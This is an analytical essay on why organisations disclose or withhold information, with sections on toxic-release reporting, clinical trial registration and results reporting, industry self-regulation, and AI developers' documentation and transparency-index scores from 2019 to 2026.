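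The government's analysis of the data is less secure than the raw data. According to *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026), the agency did not publish its estimates of that risk this year, though communities had used them for decades to hold polluters accountable. The section of law that created the inventory requires the EPA to maintain a public database of releases, but not to work out what those releases mean for the people who live nearby.

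## A condition for publication: the registration of clinical trials

Factories must report their toxic releases every year, but drug companies could once run a clinical trial, dislike the result and tell nobody except the regulator. Dickersin and Chalmers (2010), in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, describe how this distorted what doctors knew about 12 antidepressants. Companies had given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 74 studies, and the agency judged 36 of them to be negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 were published with a positive interpretation. Journal readers would therefore have thought that 94% of the studies had succeeded, while the FDA's own figure was 51%.

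In 1986 the researcher John Simes proposed an international registry of clinical trials. If researchers list a trial before it begins, readers can later see whether its results are missing. Most drug companies did not routinely register their trials for almost twenty years after his proposal.

### Registers that companies ran themselves

In 1998 the British drug company Glaxo Wellcome opened a register of its own trials. Researchers and health professionals could log in to read its study plans and unpublished data from late-stage trials. The company wanted to support systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from all the trials of a treatment.

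Glaxo Wellcome merged with SmithKline Beecham in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline, and the new company neglected the register, according to *From Optimism to Disillusion about Commitment to Transparency in the Medico-Industrial Complex* (Chalmers, 2006). Chalmers had helped found the Cochrane Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews, and had hoped in the 1990s that the industry was becoming more open. But most companies did not follow the early disclosers, Glaxo Wellcome and Schering Healthcare.

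Rivalry may have contributed to the register's decline, since Glaxo Wellcome was revealing more than most of its competitors. But the merger explains it at least as well, because the new managers had not made the promise themselves. SmithKline Beecham had also been less open about its trials. In 1998, the year Glaxo Wellcome opened its register, a SmithKline Beecham memo discussed a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The memo warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not shown the drug to work, according to *Registering transparency*, a history of the World Health Organization's trial registry platform.

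The worry in the memo was that the company would lose sales, not that rivals would copy its research. Doctors could not treat the company's silence as bad news if they did not know what the trial had found.

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding evidence that paroxetine could harm children. That month the company promised to publish the results of all trials of its marketed drugs. Chalmers pointed out that the company did not explain how the public would know whether the results were complete. The settlement required the company to post past trial data by the end of 2005 and to advertise its register in seven medical journals, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK U.S. Clinical Trial Registry Will Publicize Studies For Marketed Products* (2004).

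The settlement bound only one company. Berenson reported in *Despite Vow, Drug Makers Still Withhold Data* (2005) that Eli Lilly and some others volunteered hundreds of results over the following year, but Merck and Pfizer released less. In Britain, the industry's trade association had opened a voluntary results database in 2003, but only a few companies used it. Companies were especially reluctant to describe trials in progress because they feared competitors would use the information, according to Pharmafile's *Global industry commits to new data openness* (2005). In January 2005 the main trade associations jointly pledged to disclose those trials too, but companies could break the pledge.

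The United States had required registration of some trials since 1997, but many drug trials remained unregistered, according to *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency*. The law required sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to name the treatment but didn't specify how informative the name had to be, so a company could comply with a vague one.

### How the journals' rule worked

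In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that it would make registration a condition for publishing clinical trials. Trials that started after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before they enrolled patients, and sponsors of trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them. The registry had to be free to search and run by a non-profit organisation. At first only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, an account of the committee's work.

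The committee had no legal power, but its members included *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. An article in one of these journals can persuade doctors to prescribe a new drug and can advance a researcher's career. The rule applied to every sponsor at once, so a company that wanted to publish did not have to reveal its plans while its competitors hid theirs. Editors could also check compliance easily by comparing a trial's registration date with the date the first patient enrolled.

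The rule was particularly effective because sponsors had to register a trial before they knew how it would turn out. Suppose a company starts ten trials and expects about half to succeed. It wants to publish the successes in leading journals but cannot tell in advance which trials will succeed, so it has to register all ten. If only five articles appear, anyone can look up the other five trials and ask what happened. Registration thus removes part of the doubt that, in the disclosure models, lets firms hide bad news.

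A sponsor also cannot make up for a missed registration once patients have enrolled, so it may lose access to the leading journals before it learns that it has a result worth publishing. But the rule did not require the company in the example to publish its five failures.

### Registrations in the summer of 2005

Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73% between 20 May and 11 October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. Zarin and colleagues, who worked for the government library that runs the registry, found that most of the increase came just before and after the 13 September deadline. The number of companies registering trials grew from 328 to 575, and by October these included the 20 largest drug companies by US sales.

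Companies were under other pressures too. The paroxetine case was recent, Congress was considering a registration bill, and trade associations had advised their members to register trials from July. Universities, foundations and other non-commercial organisations, more than half of them outside the United States, had made no such joint pledge, but their registered trials of treatments rose from 273 to 4,825. That rise and the spike at the deadline are strong evidence that the journals' rule caused much of the increase in registrations.

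The rule also covered trials that the 1997 law did not, since that law applied only to trials conducted under an application to the FDA to test an experimental drug. Trials outside the law made up 4% of the industry's registered trials in May, but 45% of those that companies added over the summer.

The content of the entries improved less consistently. The table covers four companies that had entered vague treatment names, plus Novartis, which had not.

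| Company | Vague treatment names, May | Vague treatment names, October | New records with a primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | 91% | Under 1% | 20% |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 51% | 21% | 95% |
| Pfizer | 29% | 11% | 99% |
| Eli Lilly | 3% | 1% | 89% |
| Novartis | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Embarrassment may partly explain Merck's improvement. A journal editor had accused Merck, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer of "making a mockery" of the effort to make trials more transparent, according to California Healthline's *Three Pharmaceutical Companies Fail To Provide Data on Clinical Trials*. The editors had also warned that they would treat an uninformative entry as inadequate.

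The editors required a primary outcome, but the registry let companies leave the field blank. Completed fields could also be too vague to be useful. Zarin and colleagues graded 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies and found that only 31% stated both a specific measure and when researchers would take it, such as deaths from any cause at 30 days. Another 17% were as vague as "tolerability".

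Some companies said that naming the treatment and the outcome in advance would reveal commercially sensitive plans. If that explained the blank fields, they should have been most common in early trials of new drugs, but companies filled in the outcome for 79% of phase 2 trials, which are early tests of whether a drug works, and only 65% of phase 4 trials, which study drugs already on sale. A few companies with unusual habits could have produced this pattern. Still, the large differences between direct competitors suggest that company policy mattered more than any industry-wide need for secrecy.

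The journals did not fully enforce their own standard either. In *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011) examined 152 trials that member journals had published between September 2005 and April 2008. For 39% of them, researchers had left the primary outcome field blank at registration, although they had usually put the information elsewhere in the record.

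In 20 of the 123 trials whose registry records changed, researchers had added a primary outcome by the last update before publication. This could be harmless tidying, but a reader can no longer be sure that the researchers chose the outcome before seeing the data.

### Late registration and the journals that accept it

A registry protects readers best when researchers register before a trial starts. In a sample of randomised trials published in 2018, Mustafa Al-Durra and colleagues (2020) found that researchers had registered only about 42% before enrolling the first patient. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, cite more recent rates of 59% for rheumatology trials and 69% for trials in Switzerland.

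Blanco and colleagues followed 176 trials without proper advance registration that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ*, which applies the rule, between 2019 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83% of these trials late, typically by about six months, and had not registered 13% at all. Yet journals eventually published 88% of the 176. Of those, 62% appeared in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule, and researchers disclosed in only 15% that they had not met it.

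The median time from submission to *The BMJ* to publication was 12 months, so for many researchers the penalty had become a delay rather than exclusion. A gatekeeper's power depends on firms being unable to get what it controls elsewhere. Journals compete for good papers, and one that enforces the rule may lose a trial to one that does not. Journals therefore have an incentive to relax the rule, much as companies have an incentive to stop disclosing. But Blanco and colleagues did not test whether editors knowingly accepted trials that were registered late, and many editors may not have checked.

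Journals cannot verify advance registration just by asking authors. Of 72 authors who had registered late and answered *The BMJ*'s question about it, 60 wrongly said they had registered in advance, though some may have misunderstood the question. The committee has no system for verifying that other journals follow its rule. In April 2025, because of concerns about accuracy, it stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to follow the rule.

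The study provides little evidence about drug companies, since for-profit organisations funded only 8% of its trials. It also does not show how common late registration is, because it deliberately selected trials with registration problems.

### Growth outside the United States

Registration continued to grow after the first deadline. Roderik Viergever and Keyang Li (2015) found that the number of trials registered worldwide each year rose from 3,294 in 2004 to 23,384 in 2013. *The ISRCTN Register* reports that Britain's share of the trials in ISRCTN, a British registry, fell from over 90% to under 55% as researchers elsewhere began using it, partly to satisfy journals. *Trends in clinical trial registration in sub-Saharan Africa between 2010 and 2020* reports that the region's yearly registrations in ClinicalTrials.gov almost doubled, from 164 in 2010 to 322 in 2019.

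The journals' rule is only one possible cause of this longer rise. Over the same period, the World Health Organization recognised more national registries, the United States passed a stronger law, and ethics committees began to require registration. Some countries also ran more trials, which would increase registrations even if researchers were no more willing to disclose.

Chinese journals provide limited evidence of what happened where editors asked for less. *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by High-Impact Medical Journals in China* found that only 14 of 200 leading journals mentioned the international editors' committee or its guidelines in their instructions to authors. It also examined 62 trial reports from six journals that endorsed a separate set of reporting standards. Only three reports gave registration details, though researchers may have registered other trials without mentioning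 it.

### The US law on reporting results

In 2007 Congress went beyond registration and required sponsors to report the results of many trials. Sponsors generally have one year from the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. The duty applies to good and bad results, and to drugs that never reach the market (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical trial transparency enforcement*, 2026). Fines can exceed $10,000 a day, or more than $3.6 million for a year's delay.

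Few sponsors met the deadline at first. Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) studied 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012 and were probably subject to the law. Sponsors had reported results for only 13% of them within a year of the trial's end, and for 38% by September 2013.

The FDA and the National Institutes of Health issued detailed regulations in 2016, and the duty to report effectively came into force for results due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker of unreported trials. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials due to report under the new regulations. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and for 64% by the time of the study. Compliance was much better than in the earlier study, but it had stopped improving by mid-2018.

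In 2026 the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were overdue and very likely to fall under the law, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data*. Not all of these trials' sponsors were breaking the law, since some had valid permission to delay and others had submitted results that the registry was still reviewing, as Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* notes. The figure also leaves out trials whose results were reported late, so it does not measure how many sponsors missed the deadline.

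The FDA usually starts with a warning letter called a pre-notice, then sends a formal notice of noncompliance if the sponsor does not act. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. That is roughly 18 pre-notices a year. DeVito and colleagues found about 1,500 trials with no results, so a sponsor with an overdue trial had about a 1% chance of receiving a pre-notice each year.

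Waiting for a letter was a fairly safe strategy, because even a sponsor that received one could limit the damage by reporting then. When the FDA considers a fine, it takes into account what the sponsor did after the warnings, according to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement.

Campaigners petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its pre-notices. On 30 March 2026, it went further and sent reminders to sponsors and researchers with missing results. Reporting had been a legal duty for years, but a spokesperson described the messages as outreach "to promote voluntary compliance", according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*. In October the agency sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues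 noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

### Enforcement or the cost of the task

The journals' rule produced thousands of registrations within months, while more than a third of the trials in the 2020 study had no reported results over a decade after Congress passed its law. One explanation is that the journals' rule is easier to enforce. An editor can refuse an unregistered trial when the sponsor submits it for publication, whereas the FDA has to find overdue trials, check that the law covers them and pursue each sponsor.

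Another explanation is that registering a trial is easier than reporting its results. A sponsor can register a trial by copying details from a plan it has already written. To report results, it has to prepare tables of outcomes and side effects, sometimes after the research team has moved on, and may have to reveal that a drug failed. Results reporting could therefore have lagged even if both rules had been equally well enforced.

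The 1997 law helps to separate the two explanations because it required the same easy task as the journals' rule. Many sponsors ignored the law, and registrations surged only when the journals threatened to reject their papers. The comparison is imperfect because the law covered fewer trials and the paroxetine scandal happened between the law and the journals' rule. But late and incomplete registrations are also evidence against effort as the main explanation. A sponsor that registers six months late does the same work as one that registers on time, and companies often left the outcome field blank even though it takes only a line of text.

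Cost does help explain which sponsors fail to report results. Anderson and colleagues found that sponsors reported 17% of industry-funded trials on time, compared with about 6% of those funded by universities and other non-industry sources outside the National Institutes of Health. DeVito and colleagues also found better compliance among companies and among sponsors with many trials. Large companies can hire staff for the paperwork, while a university researcher may have to do it alone. Competition doesn't easily explain this pattern, since companies have more to lose commercially from a bad result than universities do.

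The journals could not have used the same threat to make companies report results, because a company that wants to hide a failed trial submits no paper for an editor to refuse. Journals also had an interest in publishing results first. In 2007 the editors said that a registry summary of fewer than 500 words would not count as prior publication, but warned that a more detailed one might. Researchers who hoped to publish in those journals therefore had a reason to post less.

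The FDA controls permission to sell drugs, which companies want even when a trial fails. It sometimes approves a drug on the condition that the company carries out further studies, and companies can also commit to such studies themselves. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them, and most of the results appeared in ClinicalTrials.gov or another publication, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026). This suggests that companies will run studies, which cost more than reporting results, when the regulator still has power over a product they are selling. But these companies also had an approved drug and probably more money than most sponsors.

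FDA approval alone does not ensure prompt reporting of trial results. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. Some of those delays were probably legal, because a company can postpone reporting while it seeks approval for a new drug.

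## Publicity, rankings and shared reputation

A sponsor that has not reported required trial results to the US registry is unlikely to be fined, but campaigners can still put its name on a public list. Publicity is cheaper than enforcement and can reach firms that no law covers. It works only if outsiders use the information firms publish and firms care that outsiders are using it.

### From published figures to pressure on a firm

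Publicity sustains disclosure when someone reads a firm's figures, compares them with other firms' figures, and acts on the comparison, for example by selling shares or writing a critical article. The firm must also expect the same to happen next year. If any of these conditions fails, the firm can publish less with little consequence.

Few people read raw data, so disclosures often reach the public through journalists. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 US plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that a plant's toxic emissions got more press coverage when more newspapers were nearby. Researchers disagree about how much residents notice. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that additional toxic-release data changed what households believed about local pollution, whereas earlier research had found no effect on household behavior.

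A crude measure can make comparisons between plants misleading. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011), in *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, note that reports on toxic releases generally emphasize total pounds. A large plant then looks bad even if it pollutes less per worker than a small one, which escapes attention.

Readers also need a way to act on what they learn. An investor can sell shares quickly, but a family living beside a chemical plant may be unable to move and may buy nothing the plant makes. Companies that sell to the public have more to fear from bad publicity. Industries that spent more on advertising were more likely to join the 33/50 Program, according to Resources.

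Pressure may fade once the figures stop being news. Graham and Miller report that toxic releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993 but by only 10% over the next five years. EPA officials offered other explanations for the slowdown, saying that companies had made the cheapest cuts first and that a booming economy had raised production. But a new way of comparing the data could revive the pressure. Almost as soon as the Scorecard website opened in 1998, the head of the chemical industry's trade association warned members that they would have to make further cuts.

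### Press and investor reactions to the first toxic-release data

The EPA published the first Toxics Release Inventory figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that newspaper and magazine journalists were more likely to write about a company's releases if it reported more pollution. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out, which would be a fall of about 0.2% for a company worth $2 billion.

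Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day their toxic emissions data became public later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This would be expected if managers were responding to investors. But investors may have sold shares in the companies they expected to face clean-up costs or stricter rules. Those companies would have cut emissions even if their managers had ignored the share price.

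Evidence on ownership also casts doubt on investors as the main source of pressure. Doshi and colleagues found that after the EPA added chemicals to the inventory, plants owned by private companies, which have no public share price to protect, improved faster than those owned by listed companies. Plants near their company's headquarters also improved faster, perhaps because senior managers care more about complaints from their own community, though they can also send experts to a nearby plant more easily.

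Investors' reactions also varied by industry. Bui found no significant share-price reaction among oil companies, and *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) reports different reactions in three highly polluting industries.

Monsanto, a chemical company, responded before outsiders reacted. It learned from the first reports that it was one of the largest polluters, and its chief executive, Richard Mahoney, pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992, although the company was not violating any environmental standard. Other companies waited until the publicity reached them. Citizens' groups paid for a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* that named the ten largest corporate polluters of land, of water and of air. According to Resources, companies that featured prominently in it immediately approached the EPA and promised to improve.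 The timing is good evidence that publicity prompted these promises, but it doesn't show whether the companies kept them.

### British universities and the trials tracker

European rules required sponsors of drug trials to post results on the EU's trial register within 12 months of completion. Many British universities ignored the rules. A parliamentary committee recommended improvements in 2013, but most of the universities' results were still missing in 2018, according to TranspariMED's *When politicians talk clinical trials* (2019).

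By then, researchers at Oxford had built a public tracker showing which sponsors had missing results. In January 2019 the committee's chair, Norman Lamb, used its data in letters telling 41 universities how each was performing, according to the Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Chair Uses EU TrialsTracker Data* (2019). Universities that did not catch up by the summer would have to explain themselves to the committee.

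*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) follows 20 large universities before and after the letters. The combined figures in the table are sums of the paper's counts for each university.

| Trials with results on the EU register | October 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the universities' rates | 29% | 91% |
| All 20 universities combined | 119 of 232 (51%) | 737 of 796 (93%) |
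| Imperial College London | 5 of 19 (26%) | 93 of 97 (96%) |
| University of Dundee | 50 of 61 (82%) | 67 of 68 (99%) |

The 29% average gives a university with one trial due to report as much weight as Dundee with 61, so it makes the starting point look worse than the combined figure does. But the combined figure is probably too high, because the tracker counts a trial only after the university has marked it as completed. The number of trials due to report more than tripled in less than three years, probably in part because universities corrected old records. Either way, the number of trials with results grew about sixfold.

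The same universities did much worse where nobody was pressing them to report. The committee had not asked about the US registry, and Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found no results there for 89.8% of 1,634 trials that had finished more than a year earlier. Almost none of these omissions broke the law, however, so the comparison does not separate the effect of publicity from that of a legal duty.

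Other European countries are a better comparison because they had the same rules. *Trends and variation in data quality and availability* covers trials that each had a single national regulator. Sponsors had posted results for 53.8% of the trials under the British regulator, but for less than 40% in every other country with a similarly high research output. The rules alone had evidently achieved little, though they gave the politicians a clear standard to hold universities to.

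TranspariMED's *Why British universities are now racing to post their clinical trial results* (2019) calls the committee's threat "a complete game changer". TranspariMED, a campaign group, had lobbied the committee, and one of the group's staff co-wrote both studies by Keestra and colleagues. Anyone can check the counts on the public registers, but the authors had an interest in crediting the letters.

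The habit of reporting results may not last. The University of Southampton's written policies scored zero out of seven for transparency in both 2018 and 2020, yet by 2021 it had posted results for seven of its eight due trials. A university can clear a backlog under pressure without changing how it handles the next trial. Since Brexit, British sponsors cannot register new drug trials on the EU register, so the tracker that exposed their unreported results will not cover those trials.

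### Scorecards for drug companies

The Good Pharma Scorecard ranks drug companies on how openly they share trial data and results. *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices among large pharmaceutical companies* (Miller, Ross and colleagues, 2019) applied it to large companies whose new drugs the FDA had approved in 2015. Only 25% fully met the standard for sharing data with outside researchers. The companies then had 30 days to amend their policies. Three did, which raised the share that fully met the standard to 33% and the median score from 63% to 80%.

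Companies evidently make some improvements quickly when someone is about to score them. These improvements were easy, since rewriting a policy takes less work than preparing data for strangers to use. Some companies had lost marks simply for not reporting how many data requests they received and what became of them. The test also lacked a comparison group of companies that received no feedback.

A later edition covered 42 companies, including smaller ones, with drugs approved in 2016 and 2017. Only seven (17%) fully met the standards, down from 33%, according to Medical Xpress (2021). The smaller companies did worse and often failed to meet even the legal reporting requirements, so the drop does not show that companies became more secretive. A low rank may do the smaller companies little harm because few patients know their names.

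Companies can also respond to a ranking without improving what it is supposed to measure. Doshi and colleagues cite two studies of graduate and professional schools in which officials at lower-ranked schools drew attention to their schools' strengths and moved resources to where they would raise the next ranking.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry's reputation

An accident at one chemical company can damage the reputation of them all. Between 1980 and 1990, a period that included the Bhopal disaster, the share of the public with a favourable view of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Jennifer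 Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Responsible Care required more than 100 practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was that antitrust law restricts how competitors can punish each other.

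King and Lenox used the toxic-release data to check whether members became cleaner. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry. Large companies and those with well-known names, which have the most reputation to protect, were more likely to be members. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members.

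Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The study therefore doesn't establish that joining slowed a company's progress, but it found no sign that joining helped.

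The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, and non-members of Responsible Care improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, membership protected a company from scrutiny. A chemical company could free-ride by joining and doing little, rather than by refusing to disclose, as in the earlier five-firm example. King and Lenox call membership a potential "smoke screen" because it makes clean and dirty companies look alike.

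The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others in a sample of 821 from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest benefit.

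One plausible reason for these results is that certifiers examined whether a company had the right management system, not how much it polluted. King and Lenox had expected outside checks to work better, but they had in mind checks by informed outsiders who could also impose penalties. Their example was the nuclear industry's safety association, which twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member. The regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

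The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2% since 2017, while the number of facilities reporting them has risen by 14%. The council deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome figure, but readers cannot tell from an industry total which companies caused the increase.

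### Why some disclosure systems improve and others decay

In 2004 Archon Fung, Mary Graham, David Weil and Elena Fagotto compared eight US disclosure systems, including financial reporting, nutrition labels and warnings about workplace hazards. They argued that disclosure works when it becomes part of routine decisions by both readers and firms. A shopper can read a nutrition label while choosing between two packets, and the manufacturer can see from its sales whether shoppers care. Disclosure changes little if readers have to go out of their way to use the information, or if firms cannot tell that anyone has used it.

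They attribute decay to politics. A few well-organized firms bear the costs of disclosure and have good reason to lobby for weaker rules, while the benefits are spread thinly over many readers, who seldom lobby. A system therefore tends to lose scope, accuracy or users unless an organized group defends readers' interests or some disclosing firms gain from stricter rules.

The toxic-release inventory fits this account fairly well. Campaigners made the data easier to use, the list of chemicals grew, and Congress reversed the EPA's attempt to shorten the forms. Sustainability reports fit too, since companies published fewer of them as investors asked fewer questions. The British universities fit only partly. Campaigners and the Oxford researchers acted for patients too scattered to act themselves, but the big improvement followed a single round of letters, before anyone had made the data part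 of a routine decision. The account may be better at predicting whether an improvement lasts than whether it happens.

Responsible Care has survived for more than 35 years with the support of the companies it covers, but there is little evidence that it made them cleaner. Firms can gain from a weak system as well as a strict one, so their support is a poor sign that a system is improving.

The eight systems were also legally required, so a firm that wanted to disclose less had to change the rules or break them. A firm in a voluntary regime can stop disclosing without doing either, so voluntary regimes should erode faster and leave their defenders less time to organize.

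### When reputation is a reason to hide bad results

Concern for its reputation gives a firm a reason to publish good results. Whether it also publishes bad ones depends on how much it would lose by staying silent. Hamilton's findings imply that the most polluting companies had the most to lose from publication, because journalists were more likely to write about them. A company that expected to lose $4.1 million by publishing its figures would have kept them secret if it expected to lose only $1 million by staying silent. The law required publication, so companies that wanted better publicity had to reduce their pollution, or at least the figures they reported. When publication was optional, concern for reputation led low-scoring health plans to withdraw their statistics and SmithKline Beecham to worry about admitting that a drug had not worked.

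A shared reputation can make even good firms prefer that a rival not disclose its problems. If the public blames the whole industry for one company's pollution, cleaner companies gain little by exposing it. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's public image without fixing the problem. These incentives make competitors unreliable judges of one another's disclosure.

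Outsiders can put pressure on organizations that withhold information by publishing a list of what is missing, as the Oxford researchers did. They could tell which results were due because the register recorded which trials had finished. AI developers similarly lose points in the yearly transparency index for what they withhold.

A ranking's criteria also affect whether firms have reason to hide bad news. A university gets the same credit on the tracker for posting the results of a failed trial as for posting those of a successful one, so it has no reason to hide the failure from the people who run the tracker. A ranking of companies by pollution, however, penalizes those that report high figures. If reporting is voluntary, such a ranking must penalize missing figures at least as heavily as bad ones, or the worst performers will do better by not reporting.

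## What AI developers document about their models, 2019 to 2026

AI developers now lose points in the transparency index for omitting many facts they used to publish. They routinely included a model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it in research papers until 2023, when OpenAI left these details out of its report on GPT-4. System cards have since grown much longer, but most of the new pages describe how a model behaves in tests rather than how the company built it.

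### From research papers to the GPT-4 report

When OpenAI described GPT-2 in 2019, it gave the model's size (1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training) and explained how it had collected text from about 8 million web pages. It published these details even though it withheld the full model for nine months for fear of misuse. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources of training text, the share that came from each, and the computing power used in training. Google gave similar details in 2022 for PaLM, a model three times as large as GPT-3.

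Researchers wrote these papers for other researchers, and a lab with impressive papers could recruit more easily. Competitors could also learn from the details, but labs had little revenue to lose yet.

OpenAI disclosed less about how it built its models after it launched ChatGPT. Its technical report on GPT-4, published four months later in March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. But OpenAI also began to say much more about risk, issuing a system card of about 60 pages with the report.

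Two months later Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Meta still published the size of Llama 2 and the amount of training data, though not where the data came from. That October, Meta ranked first in the original transparency index with 54 points out of 100.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists what the reports were supposed to contain: safety tests, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. The list does not include training data or computing power. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple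 joined in 2024.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess risks. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they were supposed to share more detail with their home governments. This exception covers much of the information that could help a developer's competitors, and each company decides for itself when it applies.

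*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. The average score for protecting a model's weights (its parameters) from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

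A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight was a promise to publish. Some high scores mean little too. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of the signatories had no models that produced either.

IBM scored 53% in this study and 95 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index, while OpenAI scored 83% and 35. The White House questions mostly concern safety practices, which OpenAI is fairly open about. But a third of the index's points are for data, computing power and methods, which OpenAI is secretive about.

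### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards a point for each of 100 indicators on which a developer publishes enough information. The 2025 edition has 34 indicators for what goes into a model, 30 for the model itself and 36 for how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025.

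Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but covered 14 developers instead of 10. The researchers had searched for public information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked developers to write reports. According to Wan and colleagues, each developer disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This was a real increase in disclosure, but it happened largely because the researchers asked for it.

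Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company that refused argued that this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses.

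Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

The average score of these nine companies fell 6 points, from 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, compared with a 17-point fall in the headline figures. Much of the remaining drop came from the change in which companies were scored, since the four newcomers averaged less than 22. The average for the six companies scored every year rose from 36 to 54, then fell to 43.

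Even the fall of 6 points comes from comparing scores under different criteria, because the researchers made many indicators stricter in 2025. A developer could previously earn a point by describing a model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. However, the 6-point figure is an average of very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven companies lost an average of about 15.

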